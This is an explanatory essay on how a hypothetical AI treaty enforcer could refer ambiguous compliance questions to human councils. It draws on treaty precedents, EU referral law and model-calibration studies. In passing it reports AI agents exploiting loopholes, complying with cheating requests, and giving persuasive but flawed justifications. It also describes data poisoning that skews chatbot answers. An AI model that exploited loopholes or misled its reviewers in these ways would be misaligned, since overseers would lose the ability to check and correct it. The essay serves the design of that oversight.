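# Referring ambiguous cases from an AI enforcer to human interpretive bodies

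## What it means for an AI enforcer to refer a case

An AI enforcer is an AI system that the parties to an international agreement authorise to judge whether they are complying with it, and to apply or withhold the consequences. Each judgment answers a *compliance question*, the question of whether particular conduct breaches the agreement. Most of these questions have clear answers, but some involve *interpretive uncertainty*, meaning that the agreement's wording doesn't settle the matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. An enforcer can be designed to recognise these cases and send them to an *interpretive body*, a human council, commission or tribunal whose reading of the agreement the enforcer must follow. Sending the question is a *referral*, and the body's answer is a *ruling*.

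No such enforcer exists, so anyone judging the design has to reason from proposals for one, from experiments in which language models (the systems behind chatbots) decline to answer hard questions, and from treaty bodies and courts that have taken doubtful cases from others for decades.

### Why rivals might want a machine between them

Two hostile states can usually describe a bargain that both would prefer to their rivalry. For example, both could stop developing some type of weapon and spend the money on something else. But neither can guarantee that it will keep its promise. Whichever side stops first makes itself vulnerable to the other, which can break the agreement whenever it would benefit. Within a country, courts backed by the police enforce agreements, but nobody does this between countries. Leskelä reports in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that, on the standard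 view in international relations theory, nations cannot avoid conflict indefinitely, mainly because they have no reliable way to commit to peace, even where they would prefer it.

An AI enforcer could serve as the missing third party. Both sides could test it before trusting it. It might inspect one side's military or commercial secrets without revealing them to the other, and it might still apply the same rules in ten years, whereas no government can promise that its successor will. But nobody has shown that an AI system can do these things while a state is trying to fool it.

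How much power the enforcer should have is a separate question. Leskelä, who writes about bargaining among advanced AI systems rather than governments, distinguishes a central arbitrator that only verifies commitments from one that punishes defectors, and thinks parties with odd or conflicting preferences could more easily accept the first. If several parties of similar strength built the arbitrator together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. Under a treaty, the enforcer could likewise certify a breach and leave the response to the states, or impose the penalty itself. A misreading of the treaty does more harm when the enforcer has more power.

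In a second design, each state deploys its own AI agents, and no machine sits above the parties. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that states build these agents, which carry out long tasks on their own after an instruction in plain language, to obey orders unless an order would breach a designated treaty. The proposal extends an earlier one by O'Keefe and others for agents that obey the law in general. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that without some such device, treaties on advanced AI face three obstacles: monitoring would expose secrets, a state that lags in AI would doubt that the leader will keep sharing the benefits once the gap has grown, and agents would exploit loopholes even without orders to do so. If the agents are built to refuse such orders, the treaty executes itself and inspectors need to see less. The design still depends on overcoming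 technical, legal and political hurdles, as the article acknowledges.

The two designs differ in who interprets the treaty. A single enforcer above the parties interprets it to judge what states have already done, and when it errs, it punishes an innocent party or lets a guilty one go. Treaty-following agents, of which there could be thousands or millions, each interpret it just before acting, and each works for a side with an interest in the answer. Only the single enforcer is an AI enforcer in the strict sense, but ambiguous clauses are a problem for both designs, and both could refer them to the same council.

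### Why the text runs out

Treaties do not settle every case. Negotiators write general words for conduct that does not exist yet, and they leave some phrases vague on purpose so that each government can sign with its own reading. Once a rule costs someone money, their lawyers, and now perhaps their software, look for conduct that the words do not quite cover. *Treaty-Following AI* declines to prescribe what future treaties should contain, but its illustrations include limits on "uncontrollably rapid automated AI research" and on actions that would "severely interfere" with national sovereignty. Reasonable governments will differ over "uncontrollably" and "severely". A more capable AI would help only up to a point, because in some of these disputes the parties never agreed on an answer.

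An AI enforcer policing the US-China understanding on military AI would have to refer nearly every case. In November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two different rules: humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The governments have yet to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement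 released after the talks contains the understanding. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control and mentions no rule about military operations.

An AI enforcer would also have nowhere to send the cases. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wondered whether the text even defines an "incident". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the same newspaper's readers not to expect an AI arms control treaty in the foreseeable future. Bessent's list of topics for the dialogue, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*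 (2026), covers testing practices, human judgment and mutual alerts, but includes no body to rule on compliance. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but it is unclear what, if anything, that round produced.

Agreements beyond the US–China pair look similar. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration to protect goods and know-how whose theft would give an adversary a "substantive" military or intelligence advantage, another term open to dispute. etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) describes plans for joint working groups but mentions no compliance body. China recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) includes a reporter's question that mentions the organisation but does not describe its powers.

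### The best reading and the convenient one

*Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways for AI agents to correctly interpret a treaty they must obey, and regards them as complementary. The agents could apply the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. Under these rules, readers interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The states could also write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up an arbitral or adjudicatory body to go with them.

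The default rules narrow the range of readings but often leave more than one. The best reading is the one a disinterested reader would choose after weighing everything. A defensible reading is one that a competent advocate could credibly argue. Government lawyers routinely work with defensible readings, and an AI agent that is loyal to its state except where the treaty forbids has a reason to do the same, because a defensible reading lets it carry out its orders. It may therefore use a loophole even when a minister has asked only for a result. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people who delegated tasks to AI agents got dishonest behaviour from them without explicitly asking for it, and in which the AI agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

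The other side sees the conduct but has to guess at the motive. The article argues that it will often assume bad faith, and that a state that means to keep its word then has trouble proving it. The treaty also restrains the parties much less than they expected if every state's agents adopt whichever defensible reading suits that state, because it then binds them only where no advocate could dispute its meaning. Instructing agents to follow the best reading does not solve this by itself, since each side's agents would still judge which reading is best. The argument for a common body is that it gives all the agents a single reading that belongs to neither side.

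Such a body can drift as small rulings build on one another, and after some years the negotiators might not recognise the rule. *Treaty-Following AI* defends treaties as a standard for AI behaviour partly on the ground that authorised governments negotiated and consented to them. On that view, every ruling that changes the meaning moves the rule further from what those governments consented to. Human officials who think a tribunal has gone wrong can stall or comply only partly, but an AI built to obey would carry out the ruling immediately, so drift matters more here than it does for ordinary courts. The obvious protection is to let the parties overrule the body by jointly stating what the clause means. The Vienna Convention already directs interpreters to take such later agreements into account.

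A more basic objection applies to any human body that decides referred cases. The AI enforcer was attractive because it would enforce a commitment even when governments no longer wanted to keep it, and a council of government appointees gives those governments influence over enforcement again. The objection has force, but the council decides only the cases referred to it, in which it was never clear what the governments had committed to. This reply fails if the share of referred cases grows large, or if a party learns to get clear cases treated as ambiguous.

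*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) had earlier proposed a different way to put human judges above AI systems. The systems would have to respect a set of rights against interference, such as the right to life and the protection of property, which a convention would list. The paper defines an AI system's behaviour as respecting those rights if and only if a particular system of adjudication would judge that it does. The AI systems learn to predict these verdicts and discard any plan that would probably be judged a violation. People rule directly in only a small minority of cases, and the AI systems train on those rulings as the correct answers. The paper offers this as a framing for future technical work, restricted to civilian uses, and does not claim to be a finished method.

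Defining the right answer as whatever the adjudicators would say makes an AI enforcer's judgments easier to test. It is hard to put a number on what a clause means, but the enforcer can estimate how likely the council is to call an act a breach, and that forecast can be scored against what the council later says. A new council has no record to learn from, however, so an enforcer built this way would have to refer more cases in its early years. The definition also hides any drift away from the treaty, because adjudicators who are right by definition cannot be accused of departing from it. States that worry about drift would do better to keep the treaty text as the standard and have the enforcer use its forecast of the council only to decide which cases to refer.

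### One referral, from detection to ruling

Suppose that a treaty caps the computing power that any one "training run" may use, because more computing has generally meant a more capable model. In a training run, a developer's computers process large amounts of data and adjust a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it does. A developer in a member state trains a model in four stages, each using 40 per cent of the permitted computing. The stages are started separately, some weeks apart, and each one after the first continues from the weights the previous one produced. Together they use 160 per cent of the cap. Do they count as one run, which would exceed the cap, or as four runs that each stay within it?

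The developer has handed over complete logs, and both sides accept them, so the facts are not in dispute. If the doubt were about whether a hidden data centre had run a fifth job, the remedy would be an inspection, and a council of treaty lawyers could not settle it.

The developer says that it made four runs, because engineers use "run" to mean a job that somebody starts and that later stops. It points out that the drafters could have capped the computing behind a model but wrote "run" instead. It adds that counting the jobs together would have awkward results, since a company that spent a month updating a two-year-old model would have to count all the earlier computing behind it, including computing that another company had used. The rival state replies that a developer could escape a cap on single jobs by stopping and restarting, and that the parties cannot have meant to agree to a cap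 with no effect. Both arguments have some merit, and better drafting would not have removed the problem. A cap on "all computing behind one model" would raise the question of whether a model is still the same one after its developer merges it with another.

Suppose the enforcer answers 10,000 compliance questions a year, or about 27 a day. Most are routine. For example, a developer declares a run at half the cap, the meter readings match, and the matter is closed. No council could hear them all. If the enforcer refers one question in a hundred, the council gets about two new cases a week. The enforcer decides the other 99 per cent, and this share is called its *coverage*.

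The four-run case starts in the same routine way. The enforcer reads the logs and finds that every job is under the cap, but that each job after the first started from the final weights of the previous one. It opens a compliance question against the developer's state, applies the treaty's rules of interpretation, and finds that the outcome depends on the meaning of "run". It then estimates how doubtful its preferred reading is, which is difficult to measure, and compares the result with the *referral threshold*, the level of doubt above which the parties want a human decision. The doubt is above the threshold, so the enforcer abstains and refers the question to a human body, which then has a duty to decide it. If the enforcer only abstained, the developer would not know whether it had broken the treaty.

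The enforcer then sends the council a file containing the agreed facts, the clause, each reading with the strongest argument for it, and an explanation of what depends on the answer. The file could also state which reading the enforcer leans toward. That would save a busy council time, but the council might then approve that reading without properly examining the others. Meanwhile the developer wants to start a fifth run, and an *interim rule* has to determine whether it may.

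The council hears both states and votes. Suppose it rules that jobs count as one run when each continues from the weights of the one before and the same developer starts them within twelve months. With the meaning settled, the enforcer adds up the four jobs, finds the total over the cap, records a breach and applies whatever consequence the treaty attaches to it. The council added the twelve-month limit, which is not in the treaty's text. The next developer to split its training will plan around that limit, and the treaty has to specify whether that developer may ask the council in advance about runs it has not yet started.

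## Which questions go to people, and who may send them

In the four-run example, everyone accepted the logs, so the dispute was only about what "run" meant. An enforcer can be in doubt for other reasons, and a council of lawyers is the right remedy for only some of them.

### Five doubts about one training run

Inspectors, not a council, should determine whether a hidden data centre ran a fifth job. But if they arrive late and find the building empty, the enforcer may be 70 per cent confident that the job ran, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough to punish a state. The parties should settle this in advance by writing a standard of proof into the treaty. If they didn't, the council has to set one, even though the case began as a question of fact.

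Referral is meant for doubts like what "run" means. More logs would not help, but other evidence might. The Vienna Convention lets interpreters consult the negotiating records when a term remains ambiguous, and those records may show what the drafters meant. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that such records are often scattered or closed to the public, and suggests that states keep authoritative digital copies. An enforcer should search these records before referring the question to the council.

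The treaty does not address some cases. Between the second and third stages, for example, the developer might have its model write and solve several million practice problems, using as much computing as a stage of training. This is hard to call training because the weights do not change, and the treaty has no clause on computing for other purposes. International lawyers have traditionally presumed that states may do whatever they have not agreed to give up, and on that presumption there is no breach. The rival will answer that the practice defeats the purpose of the cap. If the council agreed, it would be adding an obligation, which is closer to legislating than to interpreting. States may therefore prefer to fill gaps themselves and let the council say only that a gap exists.

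Two rules can also conflict. For example, the fourth stage might repair a flaw that lets outsiders take control of the model, while another clause obliges developers to repair such flaws at once. The developer cannot obey both clauses. If the treaty ranks them, the enforcer can apply the ranking. Otherwise lawyers use general maxims, such as that a later rule displaces an earlier one and a specific rule displaces a general one, but these maxims can conflict too. The competing rule may even be in a different treaty, because the Vienna Convention tells interpreters to take account of other relevant rules that apply between the parties. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the concern that a machine could search this body of law endlessly, and proposes that it consult one other area of law at a time, perhaps chosen at random, and stop when it finds guidance. This would save computing, but the outcome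 could depend on which area the machine consulted first. If an enforcer knows of two conflicting rules but no ranking between them, it should refer the case.

The last doubt is about how to respond to a breach. Suppose the council has ruled that the four jobs were one run, 60 per cent over the cap. This is the developer's first breach, and the developer disclosed everything and had a respectable argument. The enforcer might issue a warning, suspend the developer for six months or order it to delete the weights. A schedule of penalties can settle routine cases, as a table of fines does for speeding. But a state may retaliate against a severe penalty, so somebody who answers to the parties should decide whether the breach justifies that risk.

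A single case can raise several of these doubts, and the enforcer should settle the facts first. If it rechecks the logs and finds that the third job started from fresh weights, there were at most two runs in any relevant sense, each at 80 per cent of the cap, so nobody needs to interpret "run".

### Predicting the ruling instead of asking for it

The main alternative to referral is prediction, in which the enforcer estimates what the council would decide and acts on the estimate. Prediction is attractive because it takes seconds. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that under proposals for law-following AI in domestic law, the system may follow either a court's actual decision or its own forecast of what the court would probably decide. The rights proposal by Bajgar and Horenovsky relies on forecasts for all but a small minority of cases.

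Prediction works well when the council has already ruled on a very similar case. After the ruling on the four jobs, another developer might run five jobs over six months, each continuing from the weights of the last. The enforcer can forecast the council's answer with great confidence because the ruling covers this case almost word for word. If the forecast is wrong, the developer can ask the council to look again, and little harm follows as long as the penalty is reversible. A council could make forecasts reliable in more cases. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty's tribunal rule on hypothetical cases, a practice it calls jurisprudential red teaming, and that AI agents eventually extrapolate from the resulting case law. Judges often dislike hypothetical cases because nobody has a real stake in arguing them, so the council would need to appoint advocates for each side.

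Even a very accurate forecast could not replace the council's ruling in the first case about "run", just as an accurate opinion poll does not replace an election. The council could reasonably have decided either way, and its ruling added the twelve-month limit, so there was no existing answer for the enforcer to discover. An enforcer might have guessed the same number, but it would then have written the rule itself, and the states had agreed to accept a rule written by the council. The same is true of phrases that negotiators deliberately left vague for the council to settle later.

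The enforcer's forecasts of the council's rulings also become outdated. The council never sees the cases that the enforcer decides by prediction, so it can't correct the predictions. When governments replace the council's members, a machine trained on the old rulings will go on applying the views of people who have left. One remedy is to send the council a random sample of cases in which the enforcer was confident. If the enforcer was 95 per cent confident in each of 20 sampled cases, there should be about one disagreement. If the council disagrees in five, the enforcer is deciding many cases that it ought to refer.

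A state that cannot influence the council might try to influence the enforcer's forecasts instead. *Treaty-Following AI* cites a warning by the legal scholars Deeks and Hollis that governments will have an incentive to push their preferred legal views into the data on which language models train. It also describes studies from 2025 of the Pravda network, a group of websites and accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to skew chatbots' answers. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. Those narratives concerned politics rather than law. An enforcer could also be limited to authenticated rulings when making its forecasts, but if there were few rulings, it would have to rely on its general training, which outsiders can influence.

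The enforcer can act on a forecast when an earlier ruling supports it, and should refer the case when a ruling would make a new rule. Two existing systems separate routine processing from judgment reserved for people, but at very different points.

### The test-ban treaty: machines screen, governments judge

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 assigns detection to machines and leaves the conclusions to governments. *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for an International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations, and an International Data Centre, which is in Vienna. The stations record tremors, sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere, and traces of radioactive material. Software at the centre combines the signals into a list of events, with an estimated time, place and size for each, and human analysts correct the list. The centre then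 applies standard criteria to screen out events that look natural, such as an earthquake far deeper than anyone can drill, or man-made but not nuclear.

Many of the events left over are too small or too poorly recorded for the criteria to work, so the remainder is not a list of suspected tests. The protocol leaves the final judgment on the nature of any event to the states parties, so the centre never announces that a country has tested a bomb. An AI enforcer could likewise be allowed to clear cases but not to accuse anyone. It could close the file on a run at half the cap, for example, and send people every case it could not clear. This would protect innocent states from mistaken accusations by a machine, but if the enforcer could clear only 90 per cent of 10,000 questions, the remaining 1,000 would soon overwhelm the council.

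Governments decide what happens after a suspicious event. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) describes the procedure. States must address each other's concerns about compliance through the treaty organisation's Director-General and Executive Council. Any party may also request an on-site inspection. Under Article IV of the treaty, at least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote in favour for the inspection to go ahead, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. The inspectors gather facts, and the Council reviews their findings and decides whether to act further.

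Nearly all of this machinery deals with doubt about what happened, but there is also serious doubt about what the treaty means. Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, as published by the University of Oslo, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty never defines a nuclear explosion. The United States holds that the ban covers any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and has questioned whether Russia keeps to the same standard. The stations may not detect the smallest such tests, and even a perfect recording would not settle what counts as a nuclear explosion. A system that refers only unusual signals would never raise this question, so a government would have to.

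The treaty has also never entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and some have not ratified. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. For now, a preparatory commission runs the stations and the data centre, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But the Executive Council, which would vote on inspections, does not yet exist. The precedent is therefore strong evidence that rival states will accept automatic screening when the states themselves draw the conclusions, but it doesn't show how well a common body decides the cases that screening leaves unresolved.

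### The European Union's preliminary reference

The European Union has the kind of referral procedure that the test-ban treaty lacks, and has used it for decades. When a case in Lisbon depends on an unclear EU rule, Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the Portuguese judge pause the case and ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what the rule means. The judge then applies the Court's answer to the facts and decides the case. Lawyers call this a preliminary reference. Any national court may make one, but a court of last instance, whose decisions nobody can appeal, must make one if a question of EU law arises.

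If national courts of last instance took the duty to refer literally, they would have to send the Court of Justice every trivial question. The Court therefore created exceptions in CILFIT, a 1982 case in which wool importers contested an Italian health charge and the health ministry argued that the answer was too obvious to need a reference. The Court held that a court of last instance need not refer a question if it is irrelevant to the outcome, if the Court has already interpreted the provision, or if the right answer is "so obvious as to leave no scope for any reasonable doubt". An AI enforcer could adopt all three exceptions unchanged. The second would cover its forecasts in cases that nearly repeat earlier ones.

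Under CILFIT, a national court may call an answer obvious only if it is convinced that the courts of the other member states and the Court of Justice would find it equally obvious. It must also allow for the special vocabulary of EU law, read the provision in light of its context and aims, and compare the different language versions, since all are equally authentic. A national court may therefore act on its own prediction of how the Court of Justice would rule, but only when it sees no reasonable chance of being wrong.

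National courts have applied the test loosely. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Application of the Cilfit case-law by national courts or tribunals* (2019) reviewed all 28 member states of the time and found none in which courts of last instance systematically checked the conditions. Most had no clear idea of what a reasonable doubt was. Britain's House of Lords thought an answer was not clear if reaching it took extensive reasoning, while Austria's Administrative Court held that complex points of law did not in themselves require a reference. A Lisbon appeal court asked whether any lawyer, "even an ill-informed one", would choose the same reading. When judges on the same panel disagreed, more courts went ahead without a reference than treated the disagreement as a sign of doubt.

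Judges who did compare language versions usually looked at English, French and German. Lithuania's Supreme Court once checked nearly all the language versions, in a case where the Lithuanian text had "and" and the others had "or". An AI enforcer would have an advantage because it could compare every version of every clause in every case. It would have less of an advantage on the condition about other courts, because that requires knowing how people trained in other legal traditions would react.

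There is substantial but indirect evidence that courts refer too few questions. Relying partly on legal commentators, the Court of Justice's researchers list 15 member states in which courts applied the CILFIT criteria laxly. Some judges cited delay or a wish not to overburden the Court of Justice. Britain's Supreme Court once declined to refer a point that it admitted was unclear, because the dispute needed to be resolved quickly. Greek, Maltese and Romanian courts avoided references by describing the question as one of applying EU law, which is their job, rather than interpreting it. An AI enforcer could avoid referrals in the same way by labelling a doubt about the meaning of "run" as a doubt about the facts, so it should record which label it chose in each case and why.

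The number of references also varies between countries by more than population can explain. According to the annual tables in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, Bulgarian courts made 232 references between 2021 and 2025, and French courts made 107, although France has about ten times as many people. Some of the gap may come from the kinds of dispute in each country, but French judges are unlikely to meet less than half as many doubtful questions as Bulgarian ones.

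There is less evidence of over-referral. Gaudissart, in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, reports that in 2025 the Court closed 12 per cent of its preliminary references by orders under two procedural rules, which cover questions the Court has no power to answer and questions whose answer is already clear. This is a rough measure of needless references, and lower courts are free to ask about points that are already clear. Duplication is a related problem. Italian courts sent 110 references that year, half of them in February, and most of the increase came from asylum cases about the meaning of a "safe country of origin". An AI enforcer that finds the same doubt in 50 cases should refer it once.

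In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), an Italian court had already made one reference when the parties asked it, late in the proceedings, to send more questions (Wahl 2021, *CJEU Clarifies Duty to Refer for National Last Instance Courts*). The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, urged them to rethink the CILFIT test, but they kept it. *Cilfit Still Fits* observes that they passed up the chance to overhaul the three exceptions. They did ease the language condition. A national court need not examine every language version, but must take account of differences it knows about. The judges also said that a second possible reading does not by itself create a reasonable doubt, although conflicting decisions by other courts call for particular care. *The CILFIT Criteria Clarified and Extended for National Courts of Last Resort* highlights the main addition, which is that courts of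 last instance must say which exception applies, and why, when they do not refer.

References are slow. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) puts the average time for a preliminary ruling at 16.9 months in 2025, down from 17.2 the year before. The developer in the four-run example started its stages some weeks apart, so it would have finished all four long before an answer came. The Court has an urgent procedure for asylum, criminal justice and some family matters, which it uses mostly when someone is in detention or a child's welfare is at stake. It used this procedure in only four cases in 2025. One of them was registered that year and decided on 20 May, less than five months later. Gaudissart counts 88 cases, a tenth of all those brought before the Court, that came with a request or proposal for faster treatment. Only seven received it, including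 the four urgent cases.

Since October 2024 the Court has also shared references with the General Court, the EU's second court. Agence Europe's *2024 was marked by internal reform of EU institution* reports the transfer of references in six subjects. These are value added tax, excise duties, the customs code, tariff classification, compensation for delayed or stranded passengers, and trading in greenhouse gas allowances. National courts still send every question to the Court of Justice, which passes on those that fall wholly within these subjects. In 2025 it passed on 65, including 24 on value added tax and 18 on passenger compensation. It still received 580 others, closed 561, and had 772 references pending at the end of the year. A treaty council could copy the arrangement by giving small panels the familiar topics, such as metering disputes, and keeping new questions for the full membership.

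### What sets off a referral

In both precedents, someone must decide to send the case. In the EU, a national judge who is in doubt sends it, and under the test-ban treaty, a government that suspects a violation does. An AI enforcer could refer a case when it is uncertain, when a party asks, or when the question is on a fixed list.

Referral based on the enforcer's own uncertainty is the easiest kind to run, because the enforcer applies it to all 10,000 questions and no one has to complain. But it fails when the enforcer is confident and wrong. *Treaty-Following AI* repeats a concern from earlier work on law-following AI that such systems might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. An enforcer that assigned high confidence to reading "run" as "calendar year" would not refer the question. Incentives are also a problem. In the EU, the courts that had a duty to refer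 also decided whether it applied, and many read it narrowly. An AI enforcer has no professional pride to protect, but its developers might train it to refer too little to keep the council's workload down.

Letting parties request a referral catches errors the enforcer is confident about, because the state that loses has a strong reason to look for them. The test-ban treaty relies on this by letting any party request an inspection. Under EU law, the parties to a case can only ask the national court to refer a question. They cannot make it do so or take the question to the Court of Justice themselves. The test-ban approach is safer for an enforcer, provided the treaty deals with states that make requests only to gain time. However, a state can't challenge a decision it doesn't know about. If the enforcer quietly clears the four jobs after reading confidential logs, the rival state may never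 learn that the question arose. Smaller states may also stay silent for fear of offending a larger one.

A fixed list of referral triggers doesn't depend on anyone's judgment in the individual case. The parties might require referral the first time any undefined term decides an outcome, whenever two unranked clauses conflict, and before any penalty above a certain severity. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that treaties written for machines could contain automatic triggers for escalation and schedules that delegate interpretation. The EU's six transferred subjects show that a list of topics works when a registry can recognise the topic from the papers. But a question's topic is a poor guide to its difficulty. Referring every question about "training runs" would overwhelm the council with trivial ones, and the list would miss any new technique its drafters hadn't anticipated.

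Lists based on consequences are more promising, and some European courts have moved in that direction. Spain's Constitutional Court has held that a court of last instance may set aside a Spanish law as incompatible with EU law without making a reference only if there is no doubt at all, reasonable or otherwise. It tolerates less doubt when the step is more serious. Cyprus's Supreme Court has considered a reference necessary whenever the question is of general interest, while the Czech Constitutional Court has allowed courts to decide one-off questions themselves if they have no wider importance. An enforcer could follow all three by referring a mildly doubtful question if the answer would govern hundreds of later runs, and deciding an equally doubtful one itself if the facts were unlikely to recur and the penalty was small.

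A treaty should require referral to people when a step is on a short list of the gravest ones, when the enforcer's uncertainty is high enough, or when a party requests it. It should use all three triggers because they fail in different circumstances. Most referrals should come from the enforcer's uncertainty, and the parties' right of request mainly serves to catch errors that the enforcer cannot detect in its own work. The level of uncertainty that triggers a referral should depend on how much harm an error would do compared with a delay.

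### Challenging a decision not to refer

An enforcer that decides a case itself has also decided not to refer it to people, and a state may want to contest only that second decision. In the EU, whether a litigant can contest a national court's refusal to refer a question to the Court of Justice often depends on the country. Where a constitutional court can review the ordinary courts, a litigant may be able to argue that an arbitrary or unexplained refusal violated the right to a fair trial or a similar right. The Court of Justice's researchers name nine countries where top courts take this view, among them Germany, Spain and Hungary. Constitutional courts in Spain, Slovenia and Slovakia have gone further and asked or ordered a court to refer. The European Commission can also sue the member state. In 2018 the Court of Justice found that France had broken its obligations because its highest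 administrative court had failed to refer a question about tax. Finland's Supreme Administrative Court has set aside a national judgment after a later Court of Justice ruling showed that the law had not been clear.

Under an AI treaty, both the state found in breach and the state that complained should be able to challenge the enforcer's decision not to refer a question. The enforcer should not hear these challenges itself. One member of the council could screen them within days and pass on those that show a plausible second reading. States outside the dispute also need some protection, because an unpublished decision to count four jobs as four separate runs loosens the cap for everyone. The enforcer could publish a short statement of each question it closed on a disputed term, with secrets removed, and let any party ask the council to take it up. If a case must stay wholly confidential,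 somebody must check the decision on the parties' behalf. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions random audits that compare an agent's legal judgments with those of a certified AI from a third party. Two models trained on similar texts may make the same mistake, so people should recheck some cases too.

The reviewers would also need to do more than most European constitutional courts, which mainly ask whether a judge gave adequate reasons for not referring, and seldom whether the doubt was in fact reasonable. That check is useful when a judge has barely explained the decision, but it is weak against a language model, which can write a long, careful argument for either answer. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a sufficiently able system could offer justifications whose flaws nobody can detect. The reviewers should first read the clause and the agreed facts without the enforcer's reasons, decide whether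 the meaning is clear, and only then compare their reasoning with the enforcer's.

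## Measuring how uncertain the machine's reading is

If the enforcer's own uncertainty is to trigger most referrals, the enforcer has to express it as a number that can be compared with the referral threshold. In the four-run case, it might favour counting the jobs as one run, but its confidence in that reading could be 55 per cent or 95 per cent.

The number also has to describe doubt about what the text means. Researchers usually test a model's confidence on questions with known answers, such as the year a bridge opened, where confidence means the chance of being right. The meaning of "run" has no known answer until the council rules. The enforcer can instead estimate what share of qualified lawyers would accept its reading, or how likely the council is to adopt it. The forecast of the council's ruling is easier to check against later rulings, but the share of lawyers is a better guide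 to whether the clause is clear. The two estimates can differ, since lawyers might be evenly split over "run" even when everyone knows how the current council members would vote. The enforcer should still refer that case, because a forecast can't replace a first ruling.

### What the number has to do

A confidence number has good *calibration* if it matches how often the answer turns out to be right. Of the questions that the enforcer answers with 90 per cent confidence, the council should agree with about nine in ten. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, set out the usual measure, which is called expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

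calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose an enforcer answers 1,000 test questions. On 800 of them, its confidence averages 95 per cent and it is right 90 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.05. On the other 200, its confidence averages 70 per cent and it is right 50 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.20. The calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, where zero is a perfect score.

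To be useful for choosing which questions to refer, an enforcer's confidence must be calibrated and must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An enforcer that gets 88 per cent of questions right and reports 88 per cent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no basis for choosing between them. The standard score for this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

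Two models can be similarly well calibrated but differ in how well they distinguish questions that have a right answer from those that do not. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, in two ways for the same legal test. Both versions had calibration errors between 0.02 and 0.03, but one scored 0.78 and the other 0.89 at making this distinction. States that asked only for a calibration figure would have thought the two equally good.

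### Asking the model, or reading its probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, from 0 to 100, along with its answer. This works with any model and costs almost nothing. But the model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in the method makes the number match how often such answers are right.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next, and a tester can read those probabilities directly. If the enforcer must reply "A" for one run or "B" for four, and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3, its confidence in "one run" is 0.7. Companies often hide these figures from outside users, so a treaty would have to require access to them. The figures are also harder to use with models that reason at length before they answer, because a model that has written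 two pages in favour of "A" will usually give "A" a probability near 1, however close the question was.

Neither method did well in an early test. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had models predict which of two texts people would prefer. On chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo, then one of the strongest models, matched the majority of human judges about 72 per cent of the time. It was overconfident whether they asked for its confidence or read its probabilities, with a calibration error of about 0.22 either way. Its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55, against 0.64 for the probabilities.

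Newer models still have this problem. Tao and colleagues put factual questions from three collections to GPT-5-mini and found that its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.29 to 0.33. They got lower errors, 0.11 to 0.26, by drawing several answers to each question and measuring how closely they agreed in meaning. On two of the three collections, though, stated confidence was better at sorting right answers from wrong ones. An enforcer might therefore use stated confidence to rank its cases by doubt and another measure to estimate how much doubt each rank represents.

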